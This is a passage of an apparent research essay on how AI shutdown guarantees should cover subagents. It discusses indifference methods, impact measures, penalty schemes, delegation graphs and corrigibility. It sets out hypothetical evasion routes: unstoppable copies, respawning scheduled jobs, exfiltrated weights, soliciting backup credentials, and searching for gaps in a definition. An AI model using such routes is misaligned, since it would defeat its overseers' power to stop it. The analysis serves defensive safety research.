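Here R_N is the normal reward, and R_S is 0 if S is 0 and −k otherwise. The agent prepares for both requests but gains nothing by making either more likely. Suppose the script is worth 5 without a stop feature and 4 with one, and k is 100. Under the wide reading, the script without the feature scores 5 − 100 = −95 and the script with it scores 4, so the planner adds the feature. Under the narrow reading, the scores are 5 and 4, so the planner leaves the feature out. A planner built on utility indifference leaves it out under both readings, because it only compares 5 with 4. Causal indifference therefore gives the planner a reason to keep its products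 stoppable, but only those that S covers.

Carey and Everitt add two requirements that cover some cases the narrow reading leaves out. The human must be vigilant, asking for shutdown whenever carrying on has a lower expected utility than shutting down. The system must be cautious, meaning that the human's expected utility if it shuts down is at least 0, a neutral level. Carey and Everitt prove that if a system is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, the human's expected utility is at least 0. If the script will empty the project's account after the planner halts, U may be low even though S is 0, and the planner may then fail the caution requirement.

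Caution is perhaps the purest version of the third view, since it counts damage regardless of what caused it. But it concerns an average, so it can be met despite a small chance of disaster. Carey and Everitt also point out that applying it directly requires the human's true utility function. Anyone who had that function could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for a stop command.

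### What "stopped" means for a wall and a letter

Each of these versions still needs someone to define its condition, and defining "stopped" may raise the same difficulty as defining "subagent". Suppose that when the principal gives the command, the building has two walls and no roof, and a letter accepting a steel supplier's offer is in the post. The planner is responsible for both, and both will keep affecting the world. If "stopped" requires their effects to end, someone has to demolish the walls and intercept the letter. If their effects are exempt, the guarantee needs a reason for not exempting the script's effects too.

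Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to dispose of dangerous materials before it halts may satisfy the wording of that requirement in a way nobody intended. Thorstad ties his version of the shutdown problem to particular circumstances because the best way to shut down may differ between them. For example, a crane can safely freeze when it is empty but not when it is holding a beam over a road, so the guarantee has to specify the circumstances.

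Defining shutdown as whatever follows the stop command doesn't help. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* comes close to this in its single-step model, which leaves subagents for later. Its shutdown states are all those that result when the agent switches itself off, or when it waits and the human switches it off. The button works in a state if waiting there and then receiving an "off" reply leads to a shutdown state. Taken literally, this means the button works in every state, because whatever follows an "off" reply is a shutdown state by definition. A site where the script is still ordering cement would count as shut down. The paper also calls these states "absorbing", meaning that the system never leaves them. That rules out an agent that starts up again, but it doesn't clearly rule out a script that never stopped.

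Carey and Everitt say that the definition of shutdown has received only limited attention. They write that, ideally, the agent would "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly return control to the user. An agent that has built walls could not literally cease its influence while those walls are standing.

### Activity instead of lasting traces

One reply is to measure what is still going on and ignore what has been left behind. Holtman suggests that "stop" could mean minimising basic physical quantities, such as motion or the rate at which certain processes convert energy, in the parts of the world the agent owns. This assumes that something like property rights separates the agent's things from other people's. The walls pass this test because they don't move. The letter passes too, because the planner has finished writing it and the postal van belongs to someone else.

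This seems a good rule for heavy machinery, where motion and danger go together, but it is much less useful for software. The cement script runs for perhaps a second each night and uses less electricity than the site's security lights, while a pump that keeps the foundations dry uses far more and should stay on. An operator would do better to measure the kind of activity that matters, such as new payments.

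Even then, it is hard to separate activity from traces. Suppose the planner's letter asks the supplier to deliver forty tonnes of cement every Monday until further notice. After the shutdown, the letter sits in a filing cabinet, but cement arrives every week just as it would if the script had ordered it. If the guarantee covers the script but not the letter, the planner can keep its deliveries going by writing a letter instead of running a script. Covering both means treating a standing instruction as activity, even though nothing belonging to the planner is still running.

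Ownership can also change. The rented server already belongs to another company, and an agent with a reason to keep a process running could give the process away before anyone pressed the shutdown button. A property boundary is still easier to check than most because people keep records of ownership, but the guarantee would have to cover recent gifts and rentals.

### Subagents that pass the check

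A guarantee could instead limit the agent's influence, requiring that its work have little effect on the world once it stops. Armstrong, who devised the hundred-doors example, pointed out that such a limit gives the agent a reason to create powerful subagents that carefully undo their work if somebody destroys the agent. After a shutdown, the world would eventually return to much as it had been, but until then the subagents could act freely. Measuring only the final result would miss this undoing, though measuring activity might detect it.

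Armstrong works through related problems in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, using a robot on a grid. The robot receives a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty if its ability to reach a red button differs from what it would have been under some baseline. It can also build a second robot from nearby parts.

Under a "stepwise" baseline, the penalty compares what the robot does at each step with doing nothing at that step. The robot programs its assistant to stand still for two turns and then follow the robot's chosen plan. Building the assistant doesn't change the robot's own route to the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the robot does nothing, which matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the assistant does. The penalty would also stay at zero for a planner that had halted and left its copy running.

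The designers could look several turns ahead, assuming that the robot will follow some fixed policy. The robot then tells its assistant to behave well as long as the robot follows that policy and to do as it pleases otherwise. This trick does not completely free the assistant if the assumed policy is to do nothing, because a robot that actually does nothing looks the same as the robot in the calculation.

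A different baseline is a world in which the robot has done nothing since the beginning. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* reports that, with this baseline, a subagent makes no difference if the measure is "non-indexical", meaning roughly that it doesn't refer to the agent's own position or abilities. This is good evidence for the third view, because such a measure responds to a change in the world whoever makes it.

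Measures that refer to the agent's own abilities are easier to evade. In one of the grid examples, the robot is penalized if it comes within eight squares of the red button, but an assistant that doesn't take the robot's orders can go right past the button. If the designers tried to include the assistant's abilities in the measure, they would have to define "assistant", and Armstrong observes that an assistant could be a boulder that the robot has set rolling. It isn't clear what it would mean to suppose that the boulder decided to go south.

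Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, considered penalising the creation of a subagent by rewarding any state other than the one before the subagent existed. He objected that this requires a general way to identify subagents, a problem he felt was unsolvable. Defenders can answer, rightly it seems, that it only requires recognising the starting state. But almost any useful work changes that state, so the agent would also be penalised for building a wall. Armstrong also noted that the penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the one the agent would incur by doing the work itself, or creating the subagent will still be worthwhile.

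### Which baseline, and who has to meet it

A shutdown guarantee for the building project could compare the site with at least three baselines. Suppose that, after the shutdown command, the letter reaches the supplier, the script keeps ordering cement, and the site manager orders more to save a half-poured foundation. The table shows which of these events would count as a difference under each baseline.

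| Baseline | Walls | Letter arriving | Script's orders | Manager's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site at the moment of the command | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What would follow if the planner's main process simply halted | No | No | No | No |
| What would have happened if nobody had ever started the planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A planner that halts can't violate the guarantee under the second baseline, for the same reason that the robot's penalty stays at zero. The walls alone violate it under the third baseline, and so does the manager's order, since there would be no foundation to save without the planner. The first baseline allows the walls and rules out the script, but it also rules out the letter and the manager's order.

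The first baseline becomes more practical if the guarantee names a few quantities, such as the account balance and the crane's position, and allows time for work already under way. A one-week allowance lets the letter arrive and the supplier make a single delivery, but the script would violate the guarantee because it would still be placing orders on the eighth day. A script that ran for only five nights would not violate it, so the allowance should be shorter where a few days are enough to do serious harm.

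It also matters whether the condition is a test for the operator or an aim for the agent. An operator who finds a payment after the deadline can ask the manager about it. But an agent that gets a high shutdown utility only if no money leaves the account has a reason to block payments before it halts, for instance by cancelling the manager's bank card. Holtman raises the same issue with the example of an agent that has started and subsidised a hobby club, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. After the button press the agent will probably stop the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club, and whether it would then have to stop the members from starting another with their own money. If the guarantee covers only what the agent owns, the agent would not have to stop them, and they may keep building engines.

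## Fourth view: cover acts of creation and grants of authority

If the cement script and the site manager each pay the same supplier, the two payments look identical on the bank statement, but the planner gave the script access to the account, while the principal gave the manager access. On the fourth view, this history determines whether something is a subagent. A guarantee would list acts such as launching a process, training a model, issuing a credential or signing a contract, and would cover anything the planner had started or empowered through one of them.

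The best argument for this view is that launching a program happens at a particular moment and usually leaves a record. Nobody observes agency directly, as Ferreira points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), and people infer it from patterns of behaviour over time. An overseer can make the planner ask permission before a launch, log the launch, and undo it after the stop command, without knowing whether the new program adapts, has a goal or makes choices.

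| Act | Usual record | What an operator can do after the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a process | The log of the computer or cloud provider | End the process |
| Training a model | The computing bill and the saved weights | Stop its instances and delete the weights |
| Issuing a credential | The issuer's register | Revoke it |
| Signing a contract | The signed copies | Cancel it on the contract's terms, perhaps for a fee |
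| Sending weights to an outside server | A network log, if anyone kept one | Ask whoever runs the server to delete them |

The list also classifies the things in the building site example much as most people would. The script counts as a subagent, however rigid its rule is, because the planner installed it and gave it the account details. The site manager and the weather don't count, although the planner's work depends on both.

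### A penalty for creating the wrong agents

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Rubi Hudson revised in August 2026, works out a version of this approach for agents that maximise reward. Hudson treats a shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal. The basic method first gives the agent an extra choice with every action, which is to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an official channel. Refusing is free, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking the channel. The method then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

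R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + δ · [i = 1]

Here s is the current state, and a_i is an action taken while accepting updates (i = 1) or refusing them (i = 0). Q_G is the total reward the agent can expect under its original goal G, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The bonus is the same for every action, so the agent does what it would have done anyway and also accepts updates.

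To extend this to secondary agents, Hudson calls a goal "recursively corrigible" if it is corrigible and every agent that it gives a reason to create also has a recursively corrigible goal. Hudson then assumes a known set of actions, A_NRC, that create agents without this property, and subtracts a penalty δ_P from each of them:

R_P(s, a) = Q_G(s, a) − δ_P · [a is in A_NRC]

The penalty must be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest action values. Finally, Hudson applies the basic method to this penalised goal, and the option of refusing updates now also covers secondary agents.

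Suppose the planner has three ways to handle purchasing, worth 10, 9 and 4. The best and worst differ by 6, so a penalty of 7 is large enough.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Score if the first action is on the list | Score if the list omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a copy that ignores stop commands | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Start a copy that obeys stop commands | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Do the purchasing itself | 4 | 4 | 4 |

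With the first action on the list, the planner starts the obedient copy. If the penalty were only 0.5, the disobedient copy would still have the highest score, at 9.5. Because the penalty is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest unpenalized scores, a listed action always scores less than the worst unlisted one. The penalty doesn't help if every available action is on the list, since it then lowers all the scores equally, but doing nothing would usually be an unlisted option.

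If people often stopped the obedient copy, its actual value might be only 3, and the planner would do the purchasing itself. Hudson's method instead values the copy as if the planner could refuse updates on behalf of secondary agents. The copy therefore keeps its value of 9, and the planner has no reason to avoid making stoppable helpers.

Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, provided that the original goal doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. Hudson also proves that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have without the transformation, assuming roughly that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. Performance here means performance on the penalised goal. The planner does worse on the original goal, earning 9 points when it could have earned 10.

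The proof is short because the penalty keeps the agent away from everything on the list, and the proof assumes that everything else is safe.

Even a perfect list of this kind wouldn't let one command stop everything. A copy of a corrigible planner has the same corrigible goal, so starting one isn't a listed act. The copy would accept a stop command, but someone has to know it exists to send one. A guarantee therefore also needs a log of harmless-looking acts of creation.

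### Acts that nobody listed

The last column of the table shows what happens if whoever wrote the list forgot the first action. The disobedient copy then has the highest value, 10. The planner would still accept a command to shut itself down, and the theorem would still be true, since it assumes the list is right.

Hudson suggests a stopgap that lists only actions that train a network on an incorrigible goal. This list would also leave out the first action, because starting a copy of an existing model involves no training. Hudson tests the basic method in small grid worlds and with language models, but these experiments don't involve secondary agents.

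An unlisted act can be ordinary. In the example of the scheduled job that starts a new instance at two in the morning, the planner only has to edit a text file each day. If the list omits file editing, the planner can keep the work going without performing any listed act. But adding file editing to the list would mean the planner needs permission for even harmless edits, such as writing a shopping list.

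Defenders can instead have the overseer list what the planner may do, and have software between the planner and its tools refuse everything else. An omission from the list would then block some useful work but wouldn't let a subagent through. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose such software, which intercepts an agent's actions and checks each against its current permissions. They argue that these limits should not depend on how the model behaves. But they also consider it infeasible to list every permitted operation, because agents can trigger so many, and they think it more realistic to limit which resources an agent can reach.

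This seems right for the building project. There are many ways to start a program that orders cement, but the money can leave only through accounts that someone can list. Listing resources loses part of this view's appeal, though, because a program without access to the account may keep running indefinitely. It also leaves a gap between writing text and launching a program. Ibrahim and Li note that agents interpret outside text while they run and an attacker can hide instructions in a document. If other companies' agents read what the planner writes, a document can start work that no process log connects to the planner.

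### Contracts, nudges and reliance

Grants of authority have a similar problem, because an agent can get others to do work without granting them any authority. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* starts from a very broad notion of delegation, in which an agent A delegates to B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in its own plan.

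In what they call weak delegation, A believes that B can and will do the thing in time, prefers to have B do it, and so decides not to do it itself. There is no agreement or request, and A doesn't influence B. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, adds that B may be unaware of the delegation. If the planner notices that the council grits the road on frosty nights and therefore doesn't arrange for anyone else to do it, the planner has weakly delegated the gritting to the council.

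Strict delegation needs an explicit agreement. B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task, as a haulier does when it signs a contract to deliver steel. The slides *Delegation and mental states*, which build on the same theory, list a mild form between the two, in which A brings about the behaviour it wants but B hasn't agreed to anything. For example, the planner might leave scrap metal by the gate because a passing dealer takes whatever he finds there.

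A guarantee that covered weak delegation would require the council to stop gritting the road. One that covered only strict delegation would be easy to check, since agreements leave records, but it would leave out everyone the planner had steered without asking, as well as the cement script, which can't accept a task. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow B to be something that doesn't think, but only at the basic level, where the delegation exists only in A's mind. Their categories describe how A relies on B, not whether A built it, which is a good reason for the fourth view to list acts of creation alongside grants.

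Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish closed delegation, where A specifies the task completely ("Book the crane for eight on Tuesday"), from open delegation, where A names a result and B works out how to get it ("Get the steel onto the roof by Friday"). They point out that someone must check whether the task succeeded, and that A can keep this job, give it to B, give it to a third agent or leave it undone. If the planner has kept the checking for itself, halting only the planner ends the checking while the delegated work goes on, which could make that work more dangerous.

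Castelfranchi contrasts this broad notion of delegation with the one that organisations use, where A also passes on power and some responsibility. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a notion close to the organisational one for AI agents that hand tasks to one another and to people. They define delegation as allocating a task and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. They normally reserve the word for tasks too complex for a system subroutine, though they say that outsourcing simpler tasks still needs care.

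Their threshold suits a study of how to delegate well, but it would let a shutdown guarantee miss the cement script. The script's task is very simple, but it can spend the project's money. In a human organisation, complexity and authority tend to go together, since people with simple tasks seldom get unsupervised access to the bank account. Software often gives that kind of authority to a program with a simple task. The guarantee should therefore depend only on authority. It shouldn't require a transfer of responsibility either, since nobody can hold a script responsible.

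### Subagents in law

The term "subagent" was defined in law long before it was used in AI research. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, describes agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A subagent is a person the agent appoints to do something the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent must have authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

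This definition depends on consent and control, so it leaves out the council's gritting lorries. But it covers only persons. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so neither the planner nor its copy would legally be an agent, and the relevant party would be whoever runs the planner.

One of its rules is useful anyway. When a principal withdraws an agent's authority, the agent can still bind the principal in dealings with anyone who reasonably believes that the authority continues. A steel supplier who has dealt with the planner for months and hasn't heard about the shutdown may be entitled to rely on an order the planner's copy places the next day. So the operator should revoke the planner's access and also tell the suppliers about the shutdown.

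A Californian bill of 2024, SB 1047, came closer to defining the scope of an AI shutdown. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a covered model, which at first meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A full shutdown meant that three things would stop:

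- the training of a covered model
- a covered model that the developer controls
- all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls.

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with limited further training, and copies combined with other software. A developer therefore couldn't have avoided the duty by wrapping the model in a new program. A copy with enough further training became a separate covered model, and whoever did that training became its developer.

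The definition depends on descent from a model. It would have covered a copy of the planner, if the planner were large enough, but not another company's model that the planner had brought in, or the cement script, which contains no model. The words "controlled by a developer" also exclude copies that someone has stolen or downloaded. A developer can keep a promise limited in this way, but the promise leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop.

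The bill partly made up for this with a separate duty on operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed the ability to shut down any resources training or running models under that customer's control. The operator could have done this without knowing where the models came from. An ordinary rented server would probably have been too small to count as such a cluster.

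It isn't clear that any law in force in late 2026 is as specific. California's SB 53, a narrower law on frontier AI signed in 2025, contains no such shutdown duty. The stopping provisions that Perez surveyed don't settle the scope of a shutdown either.

### Following a grant back to its source

Engineers who work on access control have a more practical way to record who empowered whom. They use a delegation graph, in which each point is a person or an agent and each arrow is a grant of authority. Ibrahim and Li require every chain of grants to begin with a human user who is entitled to use the resource. An agent gets access only if such a chain reaches it and it is working within the right part of the organisation. In one of their examples, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can read a folder because Bob can, and it loses access when the hour is up.

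The graph allows an operator to work out what a stop command should affect. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing authority from AI agents, uses the rule

S = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

where G is the graph, R is the set of grants that someone has withdrawn, and reach(G) contains everything that a chain of grants still connects to the source. The backslash means "without". So S contains the agents that had authority before and have no chain left after the withdrawal.

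Suppose the principal has given authority to the planner and the site manager. The planner has given authority to its copy and a negotiating model, and both the negotiating model and the manager have given authority to a crane-booking program. The operator then withdraws the principal's grant to the planner. Chains of grants from the principal used to reach all five, but now they reach only the manager and the crane-booking program, so S contains the planner, the copy and the negotiating model. The crane-booking program keeps its authority because the manager's grant is still valid. This avoids the damage to other people's work that too wide a scope causes.

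But a booking that the program made for the planner may still be in progress. Zhu and Wang therefore use the graph to determine who may continue, and require other evidence to show whether actions already under way can still take effect. In their protocol, the crane-booking program would have to switch to the manager's grant before doing anything more, and the operator would account separately for bookings the program had already sent under the planner's grant.

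The rule in *VERA* assumes that one valid chain is enough. If a payment needs approval from both the planner and the accountant, a chain through the accountant remains valid after the planner is removed, even though one of the two required approvals is missing. Cases that require joint approval need a different rule.

A principal can also limit how many times authority can be passed on. Ibrahim and Li include a bound K on the length of a delegation chain, where K = 0 forbids any onward delegation and K = 1 allows one more step. With K = 1, the planner could pass its authority to the negotiating model, but the negotiating model couldn't pass it to a third model. This helps keep the list of subagents short enough for someone to check. But the bound limits only grants of authority, so the negotiating model could still ask a third model to draft every letter and then send the letters itself.

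This graph leaves out people who work for an agent, such as a person the planner hires, because Ibrahim and Li's chains run from a user to agents and from agents to other agents, but never back to a user. This restriction prevents loops and makes the graph faster to search. An operator could still keep a separate record of the planner's contracts with people.

All of this requires a way to tell agents apart, which is difficult when thousands of them run on the same weights. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how it behaves, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited link to a responsible human. The planner and its copy would have the same model fingerprint and probably similar behaviour, so an operator would have to rely on the key. If the planner shared its key with the copy, the key wouldn't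 distinguish them either, but revoking it would cut off both.

Ramil and colleagues limit their scheme to agents above some level of autonomy. An operator who adopted the same limit for a shutdown guarantee would have to decide how autonomous the cement script is, the kind of question the fourth view was meant to avoid. Giving an identifier to anything that receives a credential would be simpler.

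### Recruits

The planner might create nothing and instead engage some of the many capable models and people that already exist. A list of acts of creation would miss them. The list of grants covers most of the useful cases, because a recruit usually needs something from the planner, such as an email account, a payment or a password. An operator can stop the payment and close the account.

The operator usually can't stop the recruit. Ferreira distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends an agent's authority to act for someone, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. The two powers can belong to different parties, for instance when one company runs an agent on behalf of another. The principal of the building project can revoke the negotiating model's mandate, but only the company that runs the model can shut it down. The principal can therefore guarantee that recruits will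 lose their authority, but would need an agreement with every company involved to guarantee that they will be shut down.

Some recruits need no authority from the planner. Suppose the planner writes to the steel supplier's sales agent and suggests a joint delivery with three other builders. The sales agent agrees and spends a week arranging it, using its own email account and the supplier's money. The planner has given the sales agent nothing, so there is no arrow in the graph to remove.

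Defenders can reply that the sales agent shouldn't count as a subagent, because it has its own principal, who can stop it and answers for what it does. If everyone the planner had persuaded of something were a subagent, no one could keep the guarantee. This reply is convincing when the supplier knows what its agent is doing, but much less so if the planner has lied to the sales agent or has chosen it because nobody is watching it.

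The guarantee can partly cover these cases by listing requests as well as grants. The planner would log every request it made to another agent or person, and after the stop command the operator would write to each recipient to withdraw the request. An honest recruit would probably stop, much as a supplier stops accepting an agent's orders on hearing that the agent has been dismissed. The operator wouldn't write to the scrap dealer, because the planner never asked him for anything.

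An agent could also exploit the rule that protects authority from a second source. Suppose the planner persuades the site manager to give its copy a separate password "in case of an emergency". The copy then still has a valid chain of authority after the operator withdraws the planner's grant. The graph correctly shows that the manager authorised the copy, so to catch this, the operator would need the manager to remember who asked for the second grant.

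### Copies out of reach

Copying weights to an outside server is easy to list, but it is the hardest act in the first table for an operator to undo. Revoking the planner's credentials doesn't stop the copy. If the copy has its own rented server and enough money to pay for it, it can keep doing anything that doesn't require the project's account.

Authority that expires by default reduces the damage. If every grant lasts an hour unless the principal renews it, as Bob's did, even a copy nobody knows about loses access to the project within the hour. This works well against a copy whose purpose is to buy cement for the project, but less well against one that can find other resources. Ramil and colleagues assume an adversary who can copy models at negligible cost and register a valid new identity for each.

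For an act like this, an operator has to rely on prevention. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, need stricter controls than tasks that someone can undo. A guarantee could divide its list in the same way. The planner could launch a process on the project's own servers at any time, if it logged the launch. To send its weights anywhere else, it would need a person's approval, and the network would block the transfer until it was approved. Under this guarantee no outside copies should exist, so an operator who found one would know that the guarantee had already failed.

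SB 1047 provided for this kind of failure. A developer would have had to report an escape of model weights to California's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, but its duty of full shutdown would not have covered a copy it no longer controlled.

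## Whether an inexact definition or trained judgement is enough

Every definition of "subagent" considered so far misses something. A test for adaptive systems misses the cement script, and a list of forbidden acts may leave out editing a text file. People often manage with rules that have gaps. A builder whose client asks him to leave the site safe at night doesn't need a complete list of hazards, because he knows what the client is worried about and isn't looking for loopholes. Researchers disagree about whether people could rely on an AI agent in the same way. Some think a capable agent will find any gap in a definition. Others think an agent that understands why people want to stop it could judge the borderline cases itself.

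### The case for exactness

Armstrong argues that an imperfect definition of "subagent" lets an AI create a subagent that falls just outside the definition. He expects an AI to do this because a powerful subagent would help with almost any goal and would also get around many other restrictions. For example, if the designers forbid the AI to leave a certain space, it can build something that isn't confined to that space.

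Soares and colleagues make a similar argument about penalties. A designer might start with an ordinary goal and subtract points for each kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the shutdown button or building new agents without one. Soares and colleagues object that a penalty for deception makes the agent search for ways to deceive that the definition misses. They don't work out this objection for the other behaviours.

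The same reasoning seems to apply to the penalty on new agents. Suppose an unstoppable helper is worth 10 to the planner and a stoppable one is worth 8, and the designers subtract 50 for any unstoppable helper that counts as a subagent. The planner then does best by finding an unstoppable helper worth 9 that doesn't count as a subagent.

Soares and colleagues would object to this search even if they expected it to fail, because they think programmers should build a system that doesn't look for ways to harm them. They compare penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. Their argument shows why inexact definitions are dangerous, but it isn't an argument for exact ones, because a planner with a perfect definition of "subagent" might still want an unstoppable helper even if it couldn't get one.

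A search can also find gaps in a definition without having anything like a wish to evade the rules. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell designed an oscillator using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. One of the winning circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Similarly, a planner designed only to save money might compare a thousand ways to automate its purchasing. If stop features cost money and the definition requires them for every subagent, the cheapest permitted design may well be one that the definition doesn't cover.

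### How searching changes an error rate

Suppose an overseer's test catches 99 per cent of harmful designs and misses 1 per cent. If an agent picks a harmful design without regard to the test, it gets past the test 1 per cent of the time. If it considers n independent designs, the chance that the test misses at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the fraction of harmful designs that the test misses. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent.

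| Harmful designs considered | Chance of a gap if the test misses 1 in 100 | Chance of a gap if the test misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

If the overseer improves the test so that it misses a hundredth as many harmful designs, the agent has to consider about a hundred times as many designs to have the same chance of finding a harmful one that passes. To keep that chance below 1 per cent when the agent searches 1,000 designs, the overseer needs a test that misses only about one harmful design in 100,000.

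Real designs are not independent, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. A test that catches one version of the cement script will probably catch a thousand others, because they are all much alike, so an agent that tries only variations on one idea gets little more than one chance. But a single gap that covers all scripts would let every version through.

The agent also has to know which design the test will miss. If the overseer keeps the test private and stops the agent the first time it proposes something harmful, a dishonest agent gets one attempt, with a 1 per cent chance of success. The 99.996 per cent figure applies to an agent that can run the test, or a good imitation of it, before proposing anything.

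An honest agent needs a written definition that it can apply before it builds anything, but a dishonest agent can use the same definition to look for designs that fall outside it. An overseer could reduce this problem by publishing the definition and keeping a second test private, as long as the agent can't work out what that test checks.

### Leaving the line to the agent

A fifth view relies on an agent that wants people to be able to correct it to judge what counts as a subagent. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building foundation models whose one overriding objective is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. A planner built this way would not want a finished building for its own sake. It would order cement because its principal had told it to, and because a principal whose instructions have no effect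 isn't in control.

Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in the agent's structure, thoughts or actions. He explicitly includes the consequences of those actions, so the definition covers both the cement script and a letter asking a supplier to deliver every Monday until further notice. The planner would have to check whether the principal knows about each one and can easily undo it, but wouldn't have to decide whether either is a subagent.

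Harms illustrates the idea with stories about an AI called Cora and her principal, Prince. When Prince tells Cora to build a computer-chip factory and to copy herself to speed up the work, she hesitates, because a mistake in making a new agent could have consequences that neither of them foresees. She goes ahead only after checking repeatedly that he understands the risks, and then tests every copy to make sure it is corrigible to him. In another story, she could hire a laundry service, but Prince isn't available to discuss it, so she does the washing herself.

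In one story, Cora has always thought of Prince as a single, lasting person. After some reflection, she finds it more natural to separate his body, memories, legal identity and several other things, which makes "what Prince wants" ambiguous. She treats the ambiguity as a warning, tells Prince about it and keeps as close as she can to the old meaning, rather than choosing the interpretation she finds most natural. A planner could do the same if it noticed that "shut down the planner" might or might not include its copy.

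A planner whose goal is to keep the principal in control can safely use a vague concept of a subagent, as long as it asks when it is unsure whether a program counts. It has a reason to mention such programs, whereas a planner that aims only to avoid a penalty has a reason to keep quiet about them.

Harms also doubts that designers can add the subagent requirement as a separate part. He believes that the properties of a corrigible agent depend on one another, and compares solving them one at a time to making an animal by building each organ separately and then joining them. *0. CAST*, an overview of the proposal, argues that training an agent for corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is probably a bad idea.

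Developers usually describe what they want from a model by setting out several aims together, as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec do. Harms thinks that any such document risks failure if it balances corrigibility against other goals, because those goals give the agent reasons to gain power and avoid interference, and those reasons can overwhelm its corrigibility. The planner would then weigh a rule such as "keep your subagents stoppable" against all its other goals.

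### What the agent would have to understand

Harms admits that his definition leaves a lot unclear. He says it is ambiguous what it means to fix a flaw or foresee a problem, and he leaves open who counts as the principal and what counts as a consequence of an action. He also divides the world into agents and non-agents but isn't sure where corporations and trees belong, though he leans towards calling both agents.

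What counts as an agent therefore depends again on the planner's own concepts. But a mistake about this should matter less, because the planner is supposed to keep the script stoppable whether or not it considers the script an agent. A mistake about which consequences it is responsible for could matter more. If the planner thinks its responsibility for a program ends once another company runs it, it won't tell the principal what the program is doing. If it counts everything it has influenced, it will keep interrupting the principal with trivial reports. Harms recognises the second danger, and in one story Cora follows Prince about so persistently that he can't relax.

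His attempt at an exact definition had a more serious problem. He proposed to measure how much power a person has by comparing how well things turn out when the person's actions express their values with how well they turn out when the actions express some other values. A simplified version of the formula is

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random, and E is the average over all such draws. The function f(x, y) gives the world the AI brings about when a person's real values are x and their actions express y. Writing v in front of a world gives that world's score under v. Harms expected an AI that maximised this quantity to do what people's actions indicated they wanted.

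To see what goes wrong, suppose there are only two possible sets of values, which are equally likely. Each set has a best world, which scores 10 under that set and 0 under the other. A ruined world scores −100 under both. An obedient AI always brings about the world that people request through their actions. A destructive AI does the same when people's actions don't match their real values, but ruins the world when they do.

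| | Obedient AI | Destructive AI |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| v and v′ are different | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Average | 5 | 55 |

The destructive AI gets the higher score, and since people's actions usually match their values, it would ruin the world almost every time. Harms reported the flaw the year after he published the proposal, and none of the other researchers who had read it seem to have noticed the problem. He now advises people to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale, but he still thinks corrigibility is the most promising goal. The episode also weakens the case for exactness, because the formula was exact and would have been far more dangerous than the vague English sentence it was meant to replace.

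Even if the concept is good, the agent still has to learn it. Harms expects that a model trained on varied examples would first memorise specific responses and then learn a jumble of separate aims. He says the jumble would become a single aim only with luck, and that getting this to happen is hard. He had hoped that a nearly corrigible model would help its developers find and fix the remaining flaws, but he is now less confident, partly because a small change to a model's internal settings can greatly change how corrigible it is.

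It is also hard to know when the training has worked. Harms compares the training to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. The mechanic changes things until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. The mechanic can find out by driving the car, but testing a very capable AI that way could cause irreversible harm. The developers would therefore need a good theory of what to look for, which Harms thinks they currently lack.

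### Thornley's simpler target

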